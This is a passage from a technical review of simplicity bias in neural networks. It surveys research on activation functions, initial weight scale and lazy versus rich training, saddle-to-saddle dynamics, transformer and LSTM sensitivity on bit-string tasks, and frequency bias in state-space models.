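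Activation functions also differ in how their networks behave after training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph, then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks returned to low complexity, while tanh, sine and Gaussian networks kept some of the complexity they had gained in training. A trained ReLU network, like an untrained one, therefore needs precisely arranged weights to compute a complex function.

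The prefactor experiments are harder to interpret because the prefactor α affects optimization, although Teney and colleagues introduced it to avoid such side effects. The activation function receives αWx, so changing W by some amount changes the effective weights αW by α times as much. Because Adam takes steps of roughly fixed size, a larger prefactor acts like a higher learning rate as well as larger weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* divides the learning rate by α to compensate, but the best prefactors in the earlier experiments may partly reflect the learning rate.

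Periodic functions also have a specific advantage on sums modulo M. A sine unit that multiplies every input by 2π/M gives the same output for all sums with the same remainder, so the target is complex when measured by frequency but easy to build from sine units. The activation functions learned for modular addition resemble sine waves whose frequency changes with the modulus, so they fit the structure of the task and do not simply favor complexity. The Gaussian results are better evidence for a general effect of complexity, because a Gaussian is not periodic.

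For image regression, much of the gain from learning the activation function may come from fitting the training data more easily. With one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 53.1 percent with ReLU to 57.2 percent with an activation function learned on held-out data. A function learned only to reduce the training loss achieved most of this gain, reaching 56.7 percent.

Teney and colleagues also found that more complex networks were more accurate at image regression, and they attribute the gains to overcoming ReLU's simplicity bias. But complexity rises during training, and their comparison includes networks at different stages of training, so part of the correlation may arise simply because training increases both accuracy and complexity. On SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even at the same complexity.

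The transformer results don't show how the learned design affects simplicity bias, because the researchers measured speed, accuracy and prediction error but not the complexity of the learned functions. The faster convergence on addition could be due entirely to easier optimization. On nested arithmetic, the standard transformer fitted its training data but made errors on new examples, which the learned design largely avoided. The learned design must therefore have changed which function training found, but that function could be simpler or more complex than the standard transformer's.

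The tabular datasets give more direct evidence that the bias changed. Teney and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks in random directions and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. The resulting functions were much more complex around networks with a learned function for each input column than around ReLU networks, and more complex than the trained solution itself. Complex functions therefore take up more of the weight space near the trained solution in these networks, whatever path the optimizer took.

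## Initial weight size and the function reached by training

Unlike the activation function, the weights change during training, which could erase all trace of their initial values. How much of the initialization survives depends partly on its scale, because large weights need only small relative changes to fit the data.

### Lazy and rich training

In a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^D and the effect of a small change in any one weight by α^(D−1). Changing the output by a given amount therefore takes a weight change of order 1/α^(D−1), or 1/α^D relative to the weights' size. In a two-layer network, making the initial weights ten times as large cuts the relative change that training needs by a factor of 100.

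If the weights barely move, the network stays close to its linear approximation at the initial weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀)·∇f(w₀, x)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how the output for input x responds to each weight. These responses act as fixed features, and training only adjusts the coefficient on each one. This is the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime. In the rich regime, the weights change enough that the features also change and can adapt to the data.

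### One equation with two unknowns

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model simple enough to solve at every scale. Their diagonal linear network computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where

β_i = p_i² − q_i²

This is an ordinary linear model of the inputs, but gradient descent adjusts the p's and q's instead of the β's. Every p and q starts at α, so every β starts at zero. Changing the scale α therefore doesn't change the initial function.

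Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2. The network fits it whenever β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, which has infinitely many solutions. With very small steps, gradient descent reaches

β₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν)

where ν is the number that makes the equation hold. The table gives the solution for five scales.

| α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
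|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 1.197 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 | 0.827 | 1.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.915 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.005 |

At α = 10, training is lazy. The weight p₂ grows only from 10 to 10.02, while q₂ shrinks to 9.98. Because the weights change so little, each β grows at a constant rate proportional to its input, so β₂ ends up twice as large as β₁.

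Small weights have to grow by a large factor, and each grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its input. At α = 0.01, p₂ grows a hundredfold, to 1, which is enough to fit the example. In the same time p₁, which grows at half the rate, grows only tenfold, to 0.1, so β₁ is just 0.01 and the first input has little effect.

The solutions reached in the large-weight and small-weight limits are simple in different ways. The large-weight solution, (0.4, 0.8), has the smallest sum of squares of any solution, while the small-weight solution, (0, 1), has the smallest sum of absolute values and gives the first input zero weight. Which one generalizes better depends on the target. If only r of d inputs matter, the small-weight solution needs on the order of r log d examples and the large-weight solution needs on the order of d. For 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples compared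 with 1,000, ignoring constants.

Reaching the sparse limit can require extremely small initial weights. If the inputs are 1 and 1.1 and the target is 1, β₁ and β₂ grow at such similar rates that β₁ falls to 1 percent of β₂ only at α ≈ 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that some problems with many inputs need an exponentially small α. Training from such small weights is slow because the gradient is close to zero. Deeper diagonal networks, with β_i = p_i^D − q_i^D and D of at least 3, approach the same sparse solution at much larger initialization scales.

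The balance between layers also affects which regime a network trains in. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) analyzes diagonal networks in which each path has an input weight u and an output weight v, and finds that u² + v² controls the transition between the regimes. If one weight is ten times the other, u² + v² is about five times as large as for two equal weights with the same product. A network with unbalanced weights can therefore be lazy even if uv, which determines its output, is small.

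### The same transition in ReLU networks

Woodworth and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying a standard initialization by α. Every network classified all the training images correctly, but the test error was about 1.4 percent for α up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, leaving the hidden layer at its random initial weights, gave 2.7 percent, so the lazy networks did little better than a network that learns no features. As in Peleg and Hein's LeNet experiment, the scale hardly affects the prior, so the higher error at large α must come mainly from how training proceeds.

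Standard initialization (α = 1) was close to the border of the lazy regime in all their ReLU experiments. They suggest this is a good compromise, since smaller weights can improve generalization but make optimization harder.

When networks with a single input started with small weights, they learned functions that joined the training points with straight lines. Those that started with large weights learned smooth curves resembling cubic splines. The straight lines minimize the total absolute value of the second derivative, while cubic splines minimize the total of its square, which is the same contrast as in the one-equation example. Which function is simpler can also depend on the score. The function made of straight lines has kinks only at the training points, but those kinks give it more high-frequency content than a smooth curve has.

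Increasing width also pushes networks toward the lazy regime, because each weight has to change less when more units contribute to the output. Woodworth and colleagues showed this with a 10 × 10 table in which each entry was the product of one number for its row and one for its column. They trained a two-layer linear model of width k on 60 of the 100 entries, with initial weights of standard deviation α. The behavior changed at α²k ≈ 1. The model found solutions about as simple as the true table when α²k was well below 1, but when it was well above 1, the predictions for the 40 entries left out of training stayed at their random initial values.

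### What remains of the initial function

Those unchanged entries show a second way that large initial weights affect the result. Among the functions that fit the data, lazy training reaches the one closest to the initial function, with distance measured through the fixed features. It therefore preserves any part of the initial function that is consistent with the training examples.

For example, suppose a lazy model fits β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 starting from (3, −1) instead of (0, 0), and distance is measured in a straight line. The closest solution is (3.2, −0.6), which equals (0.4, 0.8), the solution closest to (0, 0), plus a leftover of (2.8, −1.4). The leftover adds 2.8 − 2 × 1.4 = 0 to β₁ + 2β₂, so it doesn't affect the prediction on the training example, but it changes the prediction for almost every other input.

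In a ReLU network, larger initial weights make training lazy and also leave more of the initial function in place after training, because the initial output grows as α^D. Researchers can remove this leftover by pairing each unit with a copy whose output has the opposite sign, which makes the initial function zero. The p's and q's of the diagonal network cancel in the same way, so its results isolate the effect of laziness.

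If part of the initial function remains after training, the harm it does should depend on its complexity. The remaining part is likely to be simple in a ReLU network with random initial weights, whereas a tanh network with large weights starts from a complex function. The scaling argument does not apply directly to tanh, whose output is bounded, but if training moves the weights only a little, the complexity that remains is a plausible reason for poor generalization.

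### Learning one unit at a time

Small initial weights can also make a network learn in stages. When all the weights are near zero, the network is close to a saddle, a point where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general account of how training then passes near a series of saddles, with the loss alternating between long plateaus and sudden drops. On each plateau, the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute, and each drop adds one or a few units to that narrower network.

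The best solution of a narrow network is also a stationary point of a wider one. Suppose one unit in a ReLU network has its best weights and all the others have weights of zero. Changing only the output weight of a zero-weight unit has no effect because the unit's output is zero, and changing only its input weights has no effect because its output weight is zero. The gradient is therefore zero for every unit, even though the network could fit the data better with more units active.

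The path between saddles can also be simple. If two ReLU units have proportional weights, their gradients are proportional too, so the weights stay proportional as they grow. Any number of such units together compute a function that a single unit could compute.

What grows during training depends on the architecture:

- Linear networks increase their rank, the number of independent input directions that affect the output.
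- ReLU networks add kinks.
- Convolutional networks add filters, also called kernels.
- Attention layers add heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights.

In linear networks, the data determine the order of learning. The weights grow exponentially from their initial size ε, fastest in the direction with the strongest correlation between input and target. Let s₁ be the strength of that correlation and s₂ that of the next strongest. When the weights in the first direction reach a size of about 1, those in the second have reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If s₂ is half of s₁, the weights in the second direction are then about 0.03 for ε = 0.001 and 0.3 for ε = 0.1. Smaller initial weights therefore make the network learn the directions more nearly one at a time.

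In a simplified attention layer without softmax, random differences between the heads determine the order instead. A head grows faster as its size v increases, roughly as dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 under this equation when the second is still at 0.04.

These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because more random draws leave smaller gaps between the initial sizes. Widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the correlations equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but did not remove them in attention layers.

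Increasing the initialization scale gradually shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned functions of roughly increasing complexity. However, networks can learn in stages without small initial weights. Linear networks that started with large, low-rank weights did so because they already behaved almost like narrower networks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks are an exception and probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so small weights at first align in one direction, as in a linear network. But doubling the input to tanh does not double its output, so units with proportional weights cannot be replaced by one unit and do not stay proportional.

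Their analysis of the growth itself covers only two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. For ReLU networks, they rely on simulations. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias for two-layer networks with small weights, without assuming conveniently structured data. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which training leaves the saddle at zero. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. One singular value therefore dominates in deep layers, but the guaranteed ratio is only 2 at layer 16.

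### A simplicity bias that scale does not change

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that larger initial weights did not make a network use more features, even though small weights may favor functions that use few. Each of their examples had 50 features, any of which was enough to predict the class. One feature separated the classes linearly, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in seven separate slabs, so a classifier using that feature needed six linear pieces.

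In one study, researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, multiplying two standard initializations by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of a feature among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's score for ranking examples by class to between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled all 49 slab features, the score stayed at a perfect 1.00. Every network therefore relied on the linear feature, whatever its initialization scale. At the standard scale, replacing ReLU with tanh did not change this.

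One possible explanation is the difference between regression and classification. In regression, a network stops changing once it fits the data exactly. The usual classification losses never quite reach zero, so the weights can keep growing until their initial size no longer matters. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) concludes that infinitely long training therefore leads to the rich solution from any initial scale. But Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues also used a classification loss on MNIST, trained until it was below 0.00001, and still found a clear effect of scale.

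The relative simplicity of the features is a more convincing explanation. In the one-equation example, both inputs are equally simple, and the scale determines whether the network uses one or both. In Shah and colleagues' data, one feature is much simpler than the others. A lazy ReLU network is also biased toward slowly varying functions, so it should tend to learn a single straight boundary rather than one with six pieces.

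The experiment could also have missed a smaller effect. The ranking score stays at 1.00 as long as every example of one class ranks above every example of the other, so it does not detect a slight reliance on the slabs. The experiment tested scales only up to 10, while the error on MNIST changed at a scale somewhere between 2 and 50.

### Starting from a complex function

Shah and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the initial function. They first trained a network only on slab features until it made no errors. They then replaced a slab feature that the network was not using with the linear one, mixed the network's weights with random weights, and resumed training. When the trained weights made up at most half of the mixture, the final network relied only on the linear feature. When they made up more than half, it still relied partly on the slabs, but much less than before. Even with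 no random weights mixed in, the network began to use the linear feature.

Researchers disagree about how much the complexity of a network's initial function affects the complexity of the function it learns. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) studied networks that each learn to represent one image. Networks with high frequencies at initialization also learned high frequencies better, and Ramasinghe and colleagues concluded that initial complexity causally influences the solution. Teney and colleagues argue in *Neural Redshift* that the architecture causes both the initial and the learned complexity. A network whose architecture favors complex functions will tend to compute a complex function both before and after training, even if the initial function has no influence on the learned one.

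To distinguish between these explanations, Teney and colleagues initialized an architecture that has a simplicity bias with weights that made it compute a complex function. Gradient descent from those weights did not lead to a complex solution, which they regard as disproving the causal claim.

Their result shows that a complex start is not enough to produce a complex solution, but the start can still matter. In the slab experiment, two networks with the same architecture and training data ended up using different features because they started from different functions. The theory of lazy training also predicts that part of the initial function survives if the weights move very little. So both the architecture and the starting point can affect the solution, and how much the starting point matters depends on how training proceeds.

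### How long a network remembers its initial scale

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* measures how the effect of the initial scale depends on the optimizer and its settings. Its main experiments used a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers and five batch sizes, and ten runs of each combination. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. All of these networks fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training images, so the initial scale still affected test accuracy after the networks had fitted the training data.

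A model with two weights, a and b, and output abx shows why the effect can last. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, with the same factor g. If training moves in infinitely small steps, the changes in a² and b² are always equal, so the difference a² − b² keeps its initial value forever. A step of finite size η gives

(a − ηgb)² − (b − ηga)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

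Each step therefore shrinks the difference by a fraction η²g², which is tiny when η is small. Near the end of training, g comes mostly from random differences between batches, and the average of g² is inversely proportional to the batch size B. The total forgetting should then depend on the sum of η²/B over all steps.

The table compares this sum with the gap between the scales with the highest and lowest average test accuracy. The sums leave out learning rate decay.

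| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Sum of η²/B | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The gap narrows as the sum grows, with one small exception. Training for longer at a low learning rate narrows it very slowly. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, reaching a sum of 4.7 would take almost two million passes through the data.

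Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, reduces a² − b² faster, by a fraction proportional to η instead of η². With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.001 left a gap of 17.4 points, and a strength of 0.005 reduced it to less than 1 point. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so the changes in a² and b² no longer cancel, and the effect of the initial weights also fades at a rate proportional to η. A standard recipe for SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the training images, eliminated the gap and reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

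The study concludes that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the prior of the random network. Its experiments do not test this directly, because the networks use batch normalization, which, like layer normalization, cancels the scale of the weights. Multiplying the initial weights by 25 therefore hardly changes the function a random network computes.

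When scaling up the initial weights leaves the output unchanged, it still makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. If the weights are 25 times as large, the gradients are 25 times smaller, and an SGD step changes the weights by 625 times less relative to their size. Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so the relative change is only 25 times smaller. The accuracy gap may therefore reflect slower effective learning more than the lasting influence of a complex initial function. Testing whether the prior still affects the function after training would require networks whose initial functions become more complex with larger initial weights, such as tanh networks without normalization.

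## Transformers and recurrent networks on bit strings

A multi-layer perceptron has separate weights for each input bit, whereas transformers and recurrent networks apply the same weights to every symbol of a string. Transformers and recurrent networks differ from each other in how they combine information across positions.

A transformer turns each bit into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector that encodes the bit's position. For each position, an attention layer then computes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. The transformer that Bhattamishra and colleagues tested adds an extra symbol to the string and computes its answer from that symbol's final vector. Any bit can therefore affect the answer directly, wherever it is in the string.

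A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a state vector h. The simplest kind, the tanh RNN, computes

h_t = tanh(Uh_{t−1} + Wx_t + b)

where x_t is the vector for the current symbol. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has a memory c, in which it mixes old and new content:

c_t = f × c_{t−1} + i × tanh(Uh_{t−1} + Wx_t + b)

h_t = o × tanh(c_t)

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recalculates for each unit at every step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has only two gates. In all these networks, the effect of the first bit in a 20-bit string must pass through 19 more updates to reach the answer, so string length acts much like depth.

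### Random transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared random networks with weights drawn from four distributions. Two produced large weights, one uniform between −10 and 10 and the other normal with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialization, which engineers commonly use. The normal version has a standard deviation of 1/√d for a layer of d units, or about 0.06 for 256 units.

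The experiments sampled 75 to 1,000 networks for each configuration and estimated average sensitivity from 10,000 strings, usually of length 20. Dividing average sensitivity by string length gives about ½ for a uniformly random function and 1 for parity.

With large weights, the transformers clustered at very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still lower than that of uniformly random functions. With Xavier weights, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, with the transformers only somewhat lower than the LSTMs. The large gap appeared only with weight distributions that engineers would not normally use.

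The gap in average sensitivity between transformers and LSTMs depends on the weight distribution mainly because the LSTMs' sensitivity changes. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) reports average sensitivity close to zero for random transformers on strings of length 100 under all four distributions tested: both Xavier schemes, uniform between −1 and 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 1.

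The theory of ordered and chaotic regimes offers an explanation for the LSTMs. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (2019) applies it to gated networks by tracking how long the states for different inputs stay correlated. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate where the chaotic regime begins. They write the standard deviation of the recurrent weights as g/√d. Without inputs or biases, every gate equals ½ when the state is zero, so a small disturbance v changes in one step to

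½v + (g/4)Rv

where R is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 1. The largest growth factor is ½ + g/4, which exceeds 1 when g is above 2.

Xavier weights have g = 1 and a growth factor of 0.75. At most about 6 percent of a disturbance remains after ten more symbols, so the early bits should have little effect on the answer. With 256 units, the uniform weights have g ≈ 92 and the large normal weights have g = 160, both far into the chaotic regime. The calculation leaves out the input string, so it is only a rough guide to these experiments, but it agrees with their main result.

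With weights drawn from a uniform distribution, sensitivity rose with depth in both transformers and recurrent networks, but even 12-layer transformers were much less sensitive than single-layer recurrent networks. Random transformers became less sensitive as their width or the string length increased, while LSTMs remained highly sensitive even at length 200.

Bhattamishra and colleagues could not fully explain the transformers' low sensitivity, but they noticed that the random transformers behaved much like transformers that attend to a single position at a time, which can compute only functions of low average sensitivity.

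### What low sensitivity leaves out

Some of the transformers' low sensitivity comes from a preference for constant functions, which random ReLU networks also show. Average sensitivity before division by length equals the average degree of a function's terms, and every term except the constant has a degree of at least 1. A function that gives both answers equally often has no constant term, so its score on 20-bit strings is at least 1/20, or 0.05. Transformers that score close to zero must therefore give the same answer to most strings. Kövér and colleagues also found that, for the vast majority of strings, flipping a single bit never or almost never changes the answer.

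Bhattamishra and colleagues also calculated three other measures for 200,000 random networks on seven-bit strings, with weights between −10 and 10: the entropy of the outputs, the fraction of inputs for which flipping some single bit changes the output, and the length of the shortest formula for the function written as an OR of ANDs. All three correlated with sensitivity. However, parity also has the highest possible score on all three, so they cannot be used to detect a preference for functions that are sensitive but have short descriptions.

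Random LSTMs are biased toward parity. Among 10 million with two layers of eight units, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits, more than 60,000 times the rate in a uniform draw from the roughly 4 billion functions of five bits. None of 10 million random transformers computed parity. This shows that transformers compute it much less often than LSTMs, but not that they are biased against it, because a uniform draw of 10 million functions would probably not include parity either.

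Parity suits a recurrent network because the network needs to remember only whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. High average sensitivity in random LSTMs is therefore not evidence that they lack a simplicity bias in the broader sense of favoring functions with short descriptions.

### Training on random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues next trained transformers and LSTMs on 20 datasets, each with 1,000 random strings of length 40 and random labels. They ran each architecture 100 times, with Xavier initialization and similar numbers of parameters. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers had much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs after fitting all the labels.

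A function with very low sensitivity can fit these labels. There are about 10^12 strings of length 40, and the 1,000 training strings almost certainly all differ from one another in several bits. A function that is constant except at about 500 training strings fits every label and has a normalized sensitivity of about 10^−9. The sensitivity the networks reach therefore depends on how they extend the labels to strings outside the training set.

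All the networks started from Xavier weights, so the large gap between random networks with weights up to 10 cannot directly explain the difference after training. The prior under Xavier weights could still contribute, because the difference in sensitivity is small on average but may be larger among the rare random networks that fit 1,000 labels. Another possibility is that training increases the LSTMs' weights until they reach the chaotic regime.

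On two collections of movie reviews, sensitivity again rose during training, but this time the transformers did not end at lower values than the recurrent networks.

### Sparse functions and label noise

A sparse function depends on only k of the n input bits, so its normalized sensitivity is at most k/n. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on the parity of four bits in strings of length 40, using 30,000 examples. The transformers generalized well. The LSTMs fitted every training example but got only about half of the new strings right, no better than chance. They did not fail for lack of data, because 30,000 examples are enough to identify the right four bits among the 91,390 possible choices.

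The contrast remained when some training labels were wrong. In one experiment, the targets were ten random functions, each depending on five bits of a 50-bit string, and 10 percent of the training labels were flipped. The transformers generalized perfectly on all ten. The LSTMs fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and scored below 75 percent on new strings. They also ended with much higher sensitivity than the targets. On sparse parity, dropout and weight penalties slowed the LSTMs' overfitting but did not prevent it, and stronger penalties stopped them from fitting the data at all.

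These results depend on the size of the task. LSTMs learned the parity of four bits in 20-bit strings. Transformers overfitted the 40-bit version when trained on only 1,000 examples, and they did not generalize well when five of 100 bits were relevant.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) added noise to the input bits instead of the labels, then tested the networks on clean strings. On sparse majority functions with modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. But transformers usually failed on random sparse functions, even when their accuracy on noisy strings was almost the best possible.

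They failed because the most accurate function on noisy strings can be simpler than the true one. Suppose the target is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If the network receives 111, the original bits were 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. That is less than half, so the constant function 0 is the most accurate on noisy strings. For parity, and for majority with an odd number of relevant bits, the true function is also the most accurate on noisy strings, so a preference for simpler functions does less harm.

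### Full parity and longer strings

The ranking reverses when the target is the parity of all the bits. On strings of length 40, LSTMs learned full parity easily with many different settings, while transformers had difficulty fitting even the training data.

Bhattamishra and colleagues combined both kinds of parity in a dataset of 15,000 strings of length 30. The label was the parity of the whole string if the first bit was 1, and the parity of four bits otherwise. The table gives approximate accuracy in percent.

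| Network | Training data | New strings, full parity | New strings, sparse parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The transformers solved the sparse half and performed at chance on the full-parity half, for an overall accuracy of 75 percent. The LSTMs solved the full-parity half and memorized the sparse half.

These results may reflect how each architecture reads a string. A recurrent network can compute full parity by applying the same rule at every step, but for sparse parity it must also track its position. A transformer receives the positions directly and can attend to the four that matter.

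A further test supports this explanation. Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols between the bits, so that the relevant bits no longer had fixed positions. The transformers' advantage mostly disappeared, and neither architecture generalized well on long strings. The task still has low sensitivity in an informal sense, because the added symbols do not affect the label, so a general preference for low sensitivity cannot fully explain the earlier advantage. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not support their hypothesis and do not regard low-sensitivity bias as a direct explanation for success on sparse functions.

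Recurrent networks also do better than transformers on parity in tests on longer strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) compared five-layer networks of about 64,000 parameters each, training them on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

| Task | Transformer | Tanh RNN | LSTM |
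|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 56 | 71 | 90 |
| Is the first bit 1? | 98 | 80 | 94 |
| Do the first and last bits match? | 99 | 60 | 83 |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | 97 | 90 | 95 |

The last three tasks, which have low sensitivity on long strings, were the only ones of the 18 on which transformers had the highest average. In a separate comparison of the best runs, with validation strings of up to 80 symbols, both recurrent networks reached 100 percent on parity and the transformer reached 60 percent. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) also found that recurrent networks can solve tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, such as parity, but transformers fail on them.

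### Gated and plain recurrent networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues included GRUs and tanh RNNs in their experiments but reported separate results only for LSTMs. Ishii, Ueda and Miyao (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Inductive Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared all three with a different measure. They recorded a network's answer after each of 100 symbols and found the strongest frequency in the resulting sequence. A network whose answer rarely changes from one symbol to the next has a low frequency.

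One experiment used 500 datasets, each with at most ten labeled prefixes of one random string, and trained ten networks of each kind on each dataset. LSTMs and GRUs learned low-frequency patterns, while tanh RNNs tended to learn higher frequencies. Adding layers lowered the frequencies further in LSTMs and, less clearly, in GRUs. Increasing the width from 200 to 2,000 units raised the frequencies slightly.

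The formula of Fioratti and colleagues suggests a reason. The direction of an eigenvalue in the complex plane determines how fast a disturbance oscillates. In a tanh RNN near the zero state, the eigenvalues fill a disk around zero, so disturbances can oscillate at any frequency, up to a change of sign at each step. In LSTMs and GRUs, the gates carry over half of the old state, which moves the center of the disk to ½. With g = 1, the disk's radius is ¼, and the fastest oscillation has a period of 12 steps. The formula describes networks before training, but Ishii and colleagues measured trained ones, so this explanation requires that the initial difference persists through training.

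Output frequency and sensitivity measure different things. For example, a network that always outputs the first bit keeps the same output as it processes the rest of the string, but flipping that bit always changes the output.

### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear state update, so researchers can calculate exactly how they respond to each frequency in their input. A common version, S4D, has n separate states. State j has a complex number a_j = x_j + iy_j and responds to an input wave of frequency s with strength

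c_j/(is − a_j)

A state's response peaks near s = y_j. In a standard initialization derived from the HiPPO method, x_j is −0.5 and y_j takes the values 0, ±π, ±2π and so on, up to about nπ/2. The response then has size 2|c_j| at its peak and about |c_j|/10 at a distance of 10 from the peak.

Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, define frequency bias as a response that varies more among low frequencies than among high ones, so the model can tell low frequencies apart but treats high ones almost alike. They prove that the HiPPO initialization has this bias, because the response varies little at frequencies far above the largest y_j. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) also concludes that S4D's initialization probably concentrates the variation in a narrow low-frequency range.

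Training barely changes this range. Yu and colleagues prove that the influence of an error at frequency s on y_j falls at least as fast as the inverse square of s when s is large. A state therefore responds mainly to errors near its own frequency and can get stuck there. When S4D was trained to read images pixel by pixel, the y_j changed by only 1.43 percent on average after 100 passes through the collection, while the coefficients c_j changed by 118 percent.

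Yu and colleagues changed the bias by multiplying the initial y_j by a factor α. They trained models to reproduce photographs, then added stripes that formed either low-frequency or high-frequency noise in the pixel sequence. At α = 1, the fraction of low-frequency noise that passed through was about 18,000 times the fraction of high-frequency noise. The ratio fell to about 600 at α = 10. At α = 100 it was 0.004, so the bias had reversed.

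A second method multiplies the response at frequency s by (1 + |s|)^β, so a negative β gives high frequencies less weight. In separate tests on grayscale images, the model performed best with α = 4, which gives it access to more high frequencies, and β = −0.5. With both methods, S4D averaged 88.26 percent on a benchmark of long sequences, compared with 84.89 percent for the original version.

Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* that the time step Δ between symbols also matters. A state with frequency y_j turns through an angle of Δy_j per symbol, and angles above π are indistinguishable from smaller ones. Suppose a model has 32 states with frequencies from 0 to 31π. At Δ = 0.001, their angles cover only the lowest 3 percent of the range from 0 to π. At Δ = 0.025 they cover 78 percent, and at Δ = 0.1 many exceed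 π and overlap with others.

Solozabal and colleagues therefore space the initial angles evenly around the full circle, regardless of the time step. With this initialization, they trained a model from scratch on PathX-256, a task with very long sequences. Earlier models had learned this task only after extensive pretraining.

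## Why transformers favor functions of low sensitivity

Random transformers, unlike random LSTMs, compute functions of low average sensitivity even when their weights are large. Trained transformers also have trouble computing the parity of a long string. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes both facts to the way attention averages over positions.

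### One bit among N

An attention head computes a weighted average over positions, in which position j has weight e^(a_j)/Σ_i e^(a_i), where the score a_j measures how well the position matches the query. If all the scores lie between −A and A, no position in a string of N bits can have a weight above e^(2A)/N. For A = 1, the largest possible weight is about 7 percent at N = 100 and 0.07 percent at N = 10,000. According to *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026), attention is often nearly uniform at random initialization, so every weight is close to 1/N.

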